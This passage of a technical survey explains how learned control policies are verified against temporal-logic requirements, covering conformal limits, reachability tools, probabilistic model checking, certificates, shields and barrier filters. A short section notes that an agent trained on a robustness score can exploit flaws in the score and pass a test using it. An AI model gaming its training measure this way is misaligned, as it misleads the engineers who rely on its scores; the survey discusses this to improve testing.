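The 95% is an average over all possible sets of 99 runs, and the true probability for any one set can be higher or lower. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the distribution of this probability. This distribution implies that about one set in twenty yields a limit that new runs reach less than 91% of the time.

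A tester who wants protection against an unlucky set can use a stricter rule from the same survey, which raises the required share of scores from 1 − δ to

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β) / 2K)

where β is the accepted chance of drawing a misleading set. With 1,000 runs and both δ and β at 5%, the limit moves from the 50th-lowest score to the 11th-lowest. With only 99 runs, the required share exceeds 100% and the rule gives no limit.

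### Predicting how an unfinished run will end

A monitor for unfinished runs can compute the lowest and highest scores still possible, but the interval often stays wide until the run ends. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) narrows it by predicting the rest of the run and using calibration runs to measure how wrong such predictions are.

In the direct method, a neural network predicts future states from those seen so far, and the monitor scores the completed trace. For each calibration run, the tester computes how much the predicted score exceeds the true one. With 99 calibration runs, the tester uses the fifth-largest excess as an allowance, C. A new run's true score is then at least its predicted score minus C, with probability at least 95%. If the predicted score for the car is 1.5 metres and C is 0.8 metres, the lower bound on its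 true score is 0.7 metres.

The indirect method sets an error allowance for each future state and then computes the worst score that these allowances permit. This shows an engineer which part of the formula might be violated. But the allowances must all hold at the same time, so the method divides the 5% among the predicted steps. With 200 steps, each gets only 0.025%, so the method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs. It also tends to give lower limits than the direct method.

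Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 in a ground-avoidance manoeuvre, where the altitude had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs to train the predictor, 5,680 to calibrate it and 100 to test it. With the direct method, the excess stayed within C in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the intended 95%.

They also tested the direct method on two neural networks that steered a simulated car through a long bend, one trained to imitate a driver and the other built around a safety condition learned from demonstrations. After the first ten seconds, the car had to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane's centre. For each controller, they used 200 calibration runs, and the excess stayed within C in 95 of 100 test runs. One run of the imitating controller violated the requirement despite a predicted score above C.

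The paper states that a run with a predicted score above C satisfies the formula with probability at least 95%. The proof supports only the weaker claim that at most 5% of all runs have a predicted score above C and violate the formula. If only one run in ten has a predicted score above C, half of those runs could violate the formula. The experiments don't show how reliable a favourable prediction is, because the reported counts of correct verdicts include runs for which the monitor gave no verdict.

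### When use differs from the test

Violation rates, conformal limits and predictions all rest on the assumption that runs in use come from the same distribution as test runs. A simulator may have the wrong tyre friction, or the car may meet more rain and denser traffic than the tester sampled. Other drivers may learn to cut in front of a car that always yields. Retraining the policy also changes the distribution, so old calibration runs no longer apply. Learned policies are especially sensitive to such changes because, as Manganaris and colleagues note, they generalise poorly to situations unlike those in training. Falsification is also often limited to familiar conditions. Shi and colleagues, for example, searched only the input ranges used in training.

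A tester can allow for a small change between test and use. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between the two. A violation rate of at most 0.3% in the test then means at most 2.3% in use. For a 95% limit on the score in use, the tester needs a 97% limit in the test. With 99 calibration runs, that is the third-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. If the difference may exceed 4 points, 99 runs are too few for a 95% limit in use. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes robust conformal prediction, which makes the same kind of adjustment for several other measures of difference.

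Weighting is less wasteful when the tester knows what has changed. If it rained in 10% of the test runs but rains 30% of the time in use, each rainy run counts three times as much and each dry run about 0.78 times as much. This works only if the car behaves in simulated rain as it would in real rain.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the change but has to observe outcomes during use. It adjusts the allowed failure probability after every prediction:

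δ_next = δ_now + γ(δ − e)

where γ is a small constant and e is 1 if the last limit failed and 0 if it held. With δ = 0.05, one failure makes the next limits stricter by as much as 19 successes relax them. Over a long time about 95% of the limits hold, but the method guarantees nothing about any single one, and it may learn of a new danger only by failing.

The robust methods require as input how much the conditions of use differ from the test conditions. Simulations can't measure this difference, so the value has to come from runs of the real system or from engineering judgement.

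### Why the training score is not enough

An agent trained to maximize a robustness score may exploit flaws in the score, and a test that uses the same score won't detect this. For example, the log-sum-exp score can be positive for a car that never enters the required band. Training could produce such a car, and it would pass that test. The ordinary true-or-false verdict would reveal the violation.

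Even if a score is sound, its average can be high when many runs violate the specification, so a test report should also give the violation rate and the lowest scores.

Some faults don't affect the formula's score at all, so a tester also needs measures that played no part in training. Song and colleagues used five kinds of requirement for their controllers:

- a safety limit that must always hold
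- the average and largest deviation from a target
- the share of time spent in a steady state
- how often the system recovers promptly from a disturbance
- whether the system does anything useful, such as moving the car at all.

Controllers can rank differently on these measures. On a water tank task, a controller trained with TD3 had a larger average error than one trained with DDPG but spent more time in the steady state. On a parking task, a DDPG controller recovered well from disturbances but violated the safety limit, and Song and colleagues consider that violation alone enough to call it unreliable.

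## Proving properties of the policy and its environment together

A proof can cover every run of the closed loop formed by the policy and its environment, while simulation covers only a sample. Marzari and colleagues distinguish step-wise verification, which checks a single decision of the policy network over a range of inputs, from multi-step verification, which checks whole runs. Step-wise tools are more mature, but temporal-logic formulas describe whole runs.

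### One decision or a whole run

For a step-wise check, the engineer chooses a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading that noise could produce in that situation. The check doesn't need a model of the environment. A verifier can treat the network's equations as constraints and search for an input that produces a forbidden output. It can also pass ranges of values through the network layer by layer to compute a set containing every possible output. If that set contains no forbidden output, the property holds. Otherwise, the set may include forbidden outputs that the network never produces, so the verifier splits the inputs into smaller pieces and tries again. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

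Some tools look for all the inputs that lead to a forbidden output, so that engineers know where to retrain. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method, PREMAP, covered 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds, and two probabilistic methods reached about the same coverage in under a second with errors below 0.1%. On a harder task, Dubin's rejoin, PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 78.7%. An incomplete list is still useful for retraining, but the inputs missing from it aren't necessarily safe.

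A policy can make the required decision at every step and still produce an unsafe run. Suppose a verifier proves that the following car's policy brakes fully whenever the gap is below 6 metres. Full braking reduces the closing speed by 4 metres per second every second. If the car is closing at 5 metres per second when the gap reaches 6 metres, the gap shrinks by another 5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 3.1 metres, to 2.9 metres, which violates the distance clause. The closing speed at 6 metres depends on the following car's earlier decisions and on the car in front, which a step-wise check leaves out.

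The opposite error is also possible. A network may choose a forbidden action for an input that never occurs in the closed loop because the policy's earlier actions prevent it.

### Following sets of states

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once. Starting from all permitted initial states, a tool computes a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, every run is safe up to the last step computed. The proof still holds if the sets are larger than necessary, but if they are much larger, they may overlap the unsafe region even when no real run enters it.

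A system with one variable shows how this happens. The state updates as x′ = x + 0.5u, the policy is u = −0.8x, and x starts between 1 and 2. The requirement is x ≥ 0. Substituting the policy gives x′ = 0.6x, so x never becomes negative. Now suppose a tool computes the range of u from the range of x, then computes the range of x′ as if x and u were independent.

| Step | True set | Computed set with x and u independent |
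|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 0.72 | −0.44 to 1.52 |

The negative values in the computed set at step 2 are a false alarm. The value −0.44 comes from combining the smallest state, 0.2, with the action the policy takes at the largest state, 1.6. The computed set becomes 1.4 times as wide at every step, while the true set shrinks. After ten steps, the computed set is about 29 units wide and the true set is 0.006 units wide.

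According to *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), some methods for neural controllers made a similar simplification by assuming that the network could output its extreme values at every state. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) warns that directly combining a good network verifier with a good reachability tool can also produce a set that is far too large.

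If we split the initial set into three pieces, 1 to 1.25, 1.25 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2, the same crude calculation gives only positive values at step 2. But the number of pieces multiplies across variables, so cutting each of six variables into three gives 729 pieces.

Taylor models address the cause of the problem by expressing each quantity in terms of the initial state. If the initial state is 1.5 + 0.5s, where s is any number from −1 to 1, then the action is −1.2 − 0.4s, the next state is 0.9 + 0.3s, and the one after that is 0.54 + 0.18s. Because the state and action share the same s, a small state can't be combined with the action for a large one, and the result is the true set, 0.36 to 0.72.

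A real network isn't linear, so the tool replaces it with a simple formula plus an error range. If the network's output is always within 0.1 of −0.8x, the error at step 2 is at most 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the computed set is 0.28 to 0.80, which still proves the requirement. For nonlinear dynamics, Taylor models use higher-degree polynomials. They can also enclose the motion between control steps.

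Star sets represent the same link geometrically. A star consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear inequalities that limit the weights. Here the pairs (x, u) form a star with centre (1.5, −1.2), one direction (0.5, −0.4), and a weight between −1 and 1. Stars suit networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. If a unit's input can be positive or negative, the exact method splits the star in two and handles each sign separately. Thirty such units could produce about a billion stars. An approximate method instead keeps one larger star that encloses both halves.

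### What current tools can prove

An annual competition runs reachability tools on closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 results, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The table gives the seconds each tool took to prove five of the requirements. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
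|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | – | – | not proved |

In the cruise-control problem, the lead car suddenly slows down, and for 5 seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The proofs cover all initial gaps between 79 and 100 metres, but only for those 5 seconds. On the quadrotor problem, CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces, while CORA didn't need to split it.

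The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with whole sets of nearby states at a time. CORA proved the second controller's requirement about 180 times as fast as the first's. A designer who plans to verify a policy therefore has a reason to consider verification time when choosing a training method.

Reinforcement learning also produced the docking controller, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable sets that CORA computes grow explosively. JuliaReach completed a proof only after the range of initial velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit.

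Long sequences of decisions are hard to verify even for small systems. The competition's cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run contains 500 decisions, each of which can enlarge the computed set. CORA's proof covers an initial set whose sides are 40% of the required length, which in four dimensions is less than 3% of the required volume.

None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the list of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. Marzari and colleagues say that multi-step verification of reinforcement learning policies has no standard benchmark. The competition's shared problems come closest, but many of its controllers were trained to imitate conventional ones, and the problems still lack a common file format.

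### A whole STL formula as one network

Most competition requirements are to stay out of a region or to reach one. *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* notes that model checking for systems with continuous motion has mainly been limited to such properties. The paper extends model checking to general STL formulas over a bounded time by translating the problem into a logical formula for a solver.

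Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, turn the robustness calculation itself into a network. Robustness needs only minima and maxima, and four ReLUs can compute the smaller of two numbers:

min(a, b) = ½ [ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)]

For a = 2 and b = 1, the four terms are 3, 0, 1 and 0, and the result is 1. A similar formula gives the maximum. The network finds the minimum of seven gaps in three rounds, by comparing them in pairs and then repeating this with the smaller value from each pair.

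The rest of the construction is a chain with one copy of the policy and one copy of the environment model for each time step. The combined network takes an initial state as its input, computes the whole run and outputs the run's robustness. Reachability analysis then gives the range of that output over all permitted initial states. If the whole range is positive, every run satisfies the formula.

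For the one-variable system and the requirement x ≥ 0 over two steps, the combined network computes min(x₀, 0.6x₀, 0.36x₀) = 0.36x₀. Its output is between 0.36 and 0.72, which proves the requirement.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method with exact and approximate star sets. In the first two systems, the state had to reach a target region within a time window and avoid two other regions throughout.

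| System | Steps | Hidden neurons in the policy | Exact: range of robustness | Exact: time | Approximate: range | Approximate: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 100 | 57 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.032 to 0.026 | 35 s |
| Three variables | 50 | 107 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.031 to 0.014 | 43 s |
| Cruise control | 53 | 60 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |

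The approximate method was 11 to 44 times as fast, but it proved only the cruise-control requirement, where the margin was large. That requirement says the gap must recover within three steps whenever it falls below a safe distance. Since the robustness never drops below 15.9 metres, and no car could gain that much in 0.3 seconds, the gap never fell below the safe distance. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the policy can recover from an unsafe gap.

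More complicated formulas take longer. On a small system with eight hidden neurons in the policy and eight in the environment model, a formula that required visits to two places in order took 78 seconds, one with three places took 1,955, and one with four took 2,369. When Hashemi's team moved the last deadline window by one step, the range became −0.33 to 0.10. The method was exact, so the negative values show that some initial states violate the formula.

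For networks with other kinds of units, Hashemi and colleagues combine simulated runs with a limit on how fast the robustness can change. Suppose the robustness is at least 0.5 at every corner of a small box of initial states and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the box is 0.2 units across, the robustness inside can't fall below 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the whole box is safe. If the result is inconclusive, the algorithm divides the box and repeats the calculation on each part. Unlike ordinary testing, this covers the states between samples, but computing a good limit takes a lot of computation. In one example, a quadrotor whose policy had 13 hidden neurons had to reach one of two regions within 20 steps and avoid a third. The initial set was divided into 64 pieces, most of which took about 40 minutes each.

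In most of these experiments, the environment model was also a neural network, trained on a million or more simulated transitions. The proofs apply to that network and do not account for its errors. In the two-variable system, the worst run has a margin of only 0.015, so a model error slightly larger than that could hide a violation.

### Computing the probability in a finite model

If the environment is random but has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a model checker can compute the satisfaction probability. Once the policy is fixed, nobody chooses actions any more, and the closed loop becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one:

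P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. For a temporal-logic task, each state of the chain pairs a state of the environment with a state of the formula's automaton.

Take the corridor with six cells, where a robot starts in cell 3 and must visit A in cell 1 and then B in cell 5, without first entering C in cell 6. The policy goes left until it reaches A and then right, but each move now goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. After visiting A, the robot is certain to succeed, because it has to pass B before it can reach C. Before that, its probability of failure h in cell c satisfies

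h(c) = 0.9 h(c − 1) + 0.1 h(c + 1)

with h(1) = 0 and h(6) = 1. Solving the four equations for cells 2 to 5 gives h(3) ≈ 0.00135, so the policy satisfies the task with probability 99.86%. A test of 1,000 simulated runs would have a 26% chance of showing no failure.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects trained policies to Storm, an established model checker for probabilistic systems. The tool builds a Markov chain by starting from the initial state, computing the policy's action, adding the possible next states, and repeating the process from those. The chain contains only states that the policy can reach. Running time depends heavily on the number of these states but hardly on the size of the network, because the tool uses only the network's outputs. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024), verification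 took 11 seconds for a road-crossing game with 496 states, but about 22 minutes for a grid world with 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions. This paper's method requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory.

Their results also show that engineers must verify a policy using the same method of choosing actions that it will use in deployment. Many training algorithms produce a policy that samples its actions from learned probabilities, but engineers can later run it so that it always takes the most likely action. In a climbing game with falling objects, one policy had a collision probability of 0 when it always took the most likely action and 1 when it sampled. The game had no time limit, so even rare mistakes could make a collision certain eventually.

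Checking how often a policy picks the best action can be just as misleading. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) has language models write the weights of small policy networks without training, and checks the policies with Storm. In one run, the language model edited a network until it chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states in a data set, but the edited policy violated a fuel-reserve requirement that the earlier version had satisfied. The language model repaired the policy after one round of feedback from the model checker.

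In a larger application, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trained a policy to schedule maintenance for three bridges on a shared budget. Storm computed a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years under this policy, although another policy achieves 0%. Gross made up the model's deterioration rates for the demonstration, so the 3.5% isn't an estimate for any real bridge.

### Certificates

A model checker has to list the states, which is impossible when they are real numbers. A certificate avoids the list. It is a function V that gives every state a number and satisfies four conditions:

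- V is never negative
- from any safe state, the expected value of V at the next step is no higher than its present value
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state
- V is at most 0.05 at the start.

Together these show that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. V is a supermartingale, meaning that it never rises on average, so if each run stops when it becomes unsafe, the average of V at the end is still at most 0.05. If 6% of the runs had become unsafe, that average would be at least 0.06, because V is at least 1 in those runs and never negative in the others.

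For the corridor, V(c) = 9^(c − 6) works until the robot has visited A, and V = 0 works afterwards. Moving left divides V by 9 and moving right multiplies it by 9, so the expected next value of V is at most 0.9V/9 + 0.1 × 9V = V. V equals 1 in cell 6 and 1/729 in cell 3, so the probability of failure is at most 0.137%, close to the exact 0.135%. The same formula works for a corridor of any length, without new equations for each cell.

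Each condition concerns a single state or step, but together they cover runs of any length. Checking single steps is therefore enough, provided someone finds the right condition to check. For the braking car, "brake below 6 metres" was the wrong one. Let v be the speed at which the gap closes. If the lead car keeps a constant speed, the quantity gap − v²/8 is the gap that would remain after full braking. A policy that keeps this quantity at 4 metres or more never violates the distance clause.

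A system that can fail with some fixed probability at every step has no certificate for unlimited time, because it is certain to fail eventually. For a run of T steps, one can let the expected value of V rise by up to c per step, and the bound becomes V(start) + cT. With V(start) = 0.01, c = 0.00004 and T = 1,000, the bound is 5%.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

V is hard to find by hand when the policy is a neural network, so researchers often train a second network to represent it. They sample states, measure how badly each condition fails, and adjust the second network to reduce the failures. The conditions may still fail between the samples, so a verifier then checks them over the whole region. If it finds a state where a condition fails, the researchers add that state to the training samples and repeat the process.

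The check can use a grid. Suppose changing the state by one unit changes the expected decrease, V(s) minus the expected next value, by at most 3. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, an expected decrease of at least 0.03 at every grid point ensures that V doesn't rise on average anywhere. A function that stays level would fail this check, so the certificate must decrease by a small margin. Covering a region one unit wide takes 50 grid points in one dimension and 6.25 million in four. Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates have the same scaling problems as network verification.

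*Neural model checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division of labour to hardware designs. It uses neural networks as certificates for LTL formulas and symbolic reasoning to prove that the certificates are valid.

Other methods train the policy and obtain the guarantee together. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes one called CLAPS, which handles tasks made up of stages such as "reach this region while avoiding that one". Guarantees for separate stages can be combined if each one holds from every state where the previous stage may end. For example, if three stages each have such a guarantee of at least 98%, the pol​icy completes all three with probability at least 94%.

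### Certificates for LTL

The 5% certificate concerns "never reach an unsafe state", whereas the decreasing ranks that Akshay and colleagues studied prove that a run reaches a target with probability 1. LTL formulas combine both kinds of requirement and add others, such as "always eventually p". Research on certificates for LTL usually covers all ω-regular properties, which are those that automata over infinite sequences can express.

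*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first such certificate. The certificate uses a Streett automaton, which has pairs of state sets that can be thought of as requests and responses. The automaton accepts a run if every pair with infinitely many requests also has infinitely many responses. For each pair, the certificate assigns a non-negative number to each combination of system state and automaton state. On average, this number must fall by a fixed amount at every request, may rise by a limited amount at a response, and may not rise anywhere else. If requests continued forever after the last response, the number would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

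This certificate proves satisfaction with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends the approach to a required minimum probability, such as 95%, by splitting the problem into a safety part and a liveness part. The certificate's conditions need to hold only inside an invariant, a region that contains every reachable state. The exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to compute, so a larger region takes its place. If that region is much too large, the certificate has to satisfy the conditions in states that never occur, and there may be no function that does so.

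A failed search for a Streett certificate doesn't show that the system violates the formula. In *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, Kura and Unno (2025) prove that stronger kinds of certificate cover more systems. A certificate of their strongest kind exists for every Markov chain that satisfies the property with probability 1. Their search algorithm looks for the second-strongest kind. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also covers properties that hold with probability below 1. For systems with countably many states, it shows that certificates can prove bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability.

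These theorems show that a certificate exists, but they don't guarantee that a program can find it or that a network of practical size can represent it. They also assume countably many states, which excludes a robot whose position can be any real number.

### The model inside the proof

Every method here proves something about a model of the environment, and small modelling choices can reverse the result. In one competition problem, a network controls a pendulum whose angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from t = 0.5 to t = 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that this requirement holds when the controller is modelled as updating its output every 0.05 seconds. immrax modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found a violation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference, so both results can be correct for their own models.

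Verification results can also depend on assumptions about people. In the competition's aircraft problem, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow the advice with different accelerations. The original requirement covers every possible choice of acceleration. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved safety if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the two aircraft closer together.

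A delay can also make a proven property fail on the real system. In the one-variable system, x stays positive forever because each step multiplies it by 0.6. If the real actuator applies each action one step late and does nothing on the first step, a state that starts at 1 becomes 1, 0.6, 0.2 and then −0.04, which violates x ≥ 0.

Engineers can make a proof hold under known uncertainty by including that uncertainty in the model. If the effect of the action is between 0.4u and 0.6u, each step multiplies x by a number between 0.52 and 0.68, and x still stays positive. Wider ranges make the computed sets larger and the proof harder. The competition's model of a wheeled vehicle includes an unknown disturbance, but its size is at most 0.0001. Marzari and colleagues observe that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*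 (2026) lists creating correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment as a current challenge.

AI models can write some machine-checked proofs about ordinary programs, where the program text exactly describes what the proof is about. They may also make it easier to prove properties of a policy together with a given set of equations for its environment, but we need measurements to tell whether those equations describe a tyre on a wet road.

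## Supervising the agent while it runs

Engineers can enforce a requirement without proving anything about the network by placing a component called a shield between the policy and the actuators. The shield replaces any action that could make a violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning and showed how to compute a shield from a temporal-logic formula.

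### Braking in time

Suppose the rear car is approaching the car in front at 4 metres per second on a wet road, where full braking reduces the closing speed by only 2 metres per second each second. Stopping the approach takes 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres, so to keep a gap of at least 4 metres, the car must start braking while the gap is at least 8 metres. At 7.9 metres, the car still satisfies the distance clause by 3.9 metres, but no action can prevent a violation. An online robustness interval that ignores braking distances would still include positive scores then.

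At closing speed v, the car can satisfy the distance clause if the gap is at least 4 + v²/4 metres. A shield keeps the car in these states. If it acts once a second, it has to check where the proposed action would put the car one second later. Suppose the gap is 11 metres and the closing speed is 4 m/s. Keeping a steady speed would reduce the gap to 7 metres, but 8 are required, so the shield replaces this action. Braking at half strength is enough, because it leads to a gap of 7.5 metres at a closing speed of 3 m/s, which requires only 6.25 metres. If the gap were 12 metres at the same initial closing speed, the shield would allow the car to keep a steady speed but not to accelerate.

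These numbers assume that the car in front keeps its speed. If that car might brake at up to 1 metre per second every second, the following car can count on reducing the closing speed by only 1 metre per second every second. It could then need 8 metres to stop the approach, so it must start braking at 12 metres. A shield that has to allow for more possibilities intervenes earlier.

### Computing a shield from a finite model

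Alshiekh and colleagues find the safe states by solving a game. They translate the safety requirement into one automaton and describe the environment with another, called the abstraction, which specifies what could happen after each action. In the game, the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the run violates the requirement.

To build the shield, an algorithm starts with all states that don't yet violate the requirement. It removes every state where, for some observation, no action leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states are the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a state in it.

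One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off up to 1 litre per second, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The game for this task has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nobody draws any water.

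The size of the network doesn't affect this computation, and the abstraction needs only the features that matter for safety. In the Atari game Seaquest, a network chose a submarine's moves from screen images, while the shield used only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's performance. But it took these values directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to measure them, and a sensor error could lead the shield to allow an unsafe action.

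In a small driving task, a shielded agent never hit a wall and learned faster than an unshielded agent, which was still hitting walls at the end of training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the requirement and block an action only when the abstraction makes this necessary. Neither result is guaranteed if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. The number of game states multiplies with each added feature, and Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems.

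### Barrier functions as filters

For real-valued quantities such as gaps and speeds, a control barrier function replaces the list of allowed states with a formula b that is zero or positive in those states and negative elsewhere. For the car on the wet road, we can use

b = gap − 4 − v²/4

A filter then makes the smallest change to the agent's action that satisfies

ḃ + γb ≥ 0

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, b may fall quickly. At the boundary, where b = 0, it may not fall at all. With γ = 1 and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, the filter requires the following.

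| Gap (metres) | b | Least braking (metres per second, every second) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | −1 (the car may accelerate slightly) |
| 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |

The filter brakes earlier and more gently than a shield that intervenes only at the last moment. It requires equations for how actions change the state, and its guarantee holds only if there is always an available action that satisfies the condition. Like the certificates used to prove properties of a closed loop, b gives a guarantee for runs of any length, but this guarantee holds for any policy behind the filter.

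For STL formulas, the allowed set has to change over time. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) uses barrier functions that depend on both time and the state. For example, if a robot must reach a charger before a deadline, the allowed set can shrink towards the charger as the deadline approaches. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) uses spatiotemporal tubes to extend barrier functions to all STL formulas.

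Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, apply such a filter throughout training, with targets that move unpredictably. For a single target, their barrier function is the time the robot has to spare:

b = τ − (D + wτ)/(u − d)

Here τ is the time left, D is the distance to the target, w is the target's top speed, u is the robot's top speed and d is the largest disturbance. Suppose a charger is 20 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second, the robot can move at 2 metres per second, a disturbance can slow it by up to 0.5 metres per second, and 40 seconds remain. In the worst case, the charger ends up 40 metres away and the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, so it arrives in 26.7 seconds with 13.3 seconds to spare. With several targets, an algorithm first finds an order in which the robot can reach them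 all in time, and the filter then applies the condition to the most urgent target.

In simulated episodes of 300 steps, a robot earned rewards for reaching and monitoring a goal region. It also had to meet one of two requirements.

| Requirement | Satisfied during training |
|---|---|
| Visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps | 99.56% |
| Stay at one moving target for 10 steps early on and at another for 10 steps later, and visit a charger in every window of 110 steps | 95.2% |

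The robot earned less reward than one trained without these requirements, especially with the second. Some of this loss would occur without the filter, since any robot that visits chargers spends time away from the goal.

Most violations were late arrivals. When the robot can't move fast enough to satisfy the filter's condition, the filter relaxes the condition by ε. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the resulting delay is at most ε/γ. But the filter sets ε during the run, so an engineer can't use this bound to work out beforehand how late the robot could be. They describe their method as model-free, yet it assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, up to a known speed. A car can't do this, and they leave the analysis of more complex vehicles to future work.

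### When some risk is unavoidable

In a random environment, every useful action may carry a small risk, so a shield that allows no risk may block most of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilistic model checking to compute the risks. Its shield blocks an action if its risk is too high relative to that of the safest action in the same state.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this rule doesn't limit the total risk. We can picture one of their examples as a robot passing three places. At the first two it can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% risk of an accident, and at the third a 10% risk is unavoidable. Each shortcut raises the risk for the rest of the trip from 10% to 19%. A shield that accepts up to twice the lowest risk allows both shortcuts, for a total risk of 27.1%.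 If the total risk may not exceed 20%, the robot can take either shortcut but not both, so the shield has to take earlier actions into account.

Even a shield with a complete record of the run can't always tell whether a policy exceeds the accepted risk. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two rooms, each with a switch that always causes an accident, and the accepted risk is 50%. A policy that presses the switch in only one of the rooms has a risk of 50%, which is acceptable. A policy that presses the switch in whichever room it enters has a risk of 100%. When the robot is about to press the left switch, nothing in the run shows what it would have done in the right room. A shield therefore has to block one of the acceptable policies or allow the unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues prove that this problem can arise for every accepted risk strictly between 0% and 100%.

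One of their remedies is a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst possible behaviour in the branches the run didn't take. It guarantees that the limit holds, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions a classical shield permits. Another shield starts with the lowest-risk actions and adds risky choices from earlier runs one at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It must wait until a run ends before adding anything, because otherwise it could start from the same permissions each time and permit the left switch in one run and the right switch in another.

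These shields need the environment's transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates ranges for them from samples and guards against the worst values in each range, so its guarantee holds with high confidence. The agent's return improved with more samples. The paper also proves that its shield allows every policy that is safe under these worst-case values and no others. This fits the theorem of Heck and colleagues only if the two papers define shields differently, for example if the agent must declare in advance how it will divide the accepted risk between the rooms. An engineer who doesn't trust the probabilities at all can use the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to replace random transitions with an opponent's choices, so that the shield again guards against the worst case.

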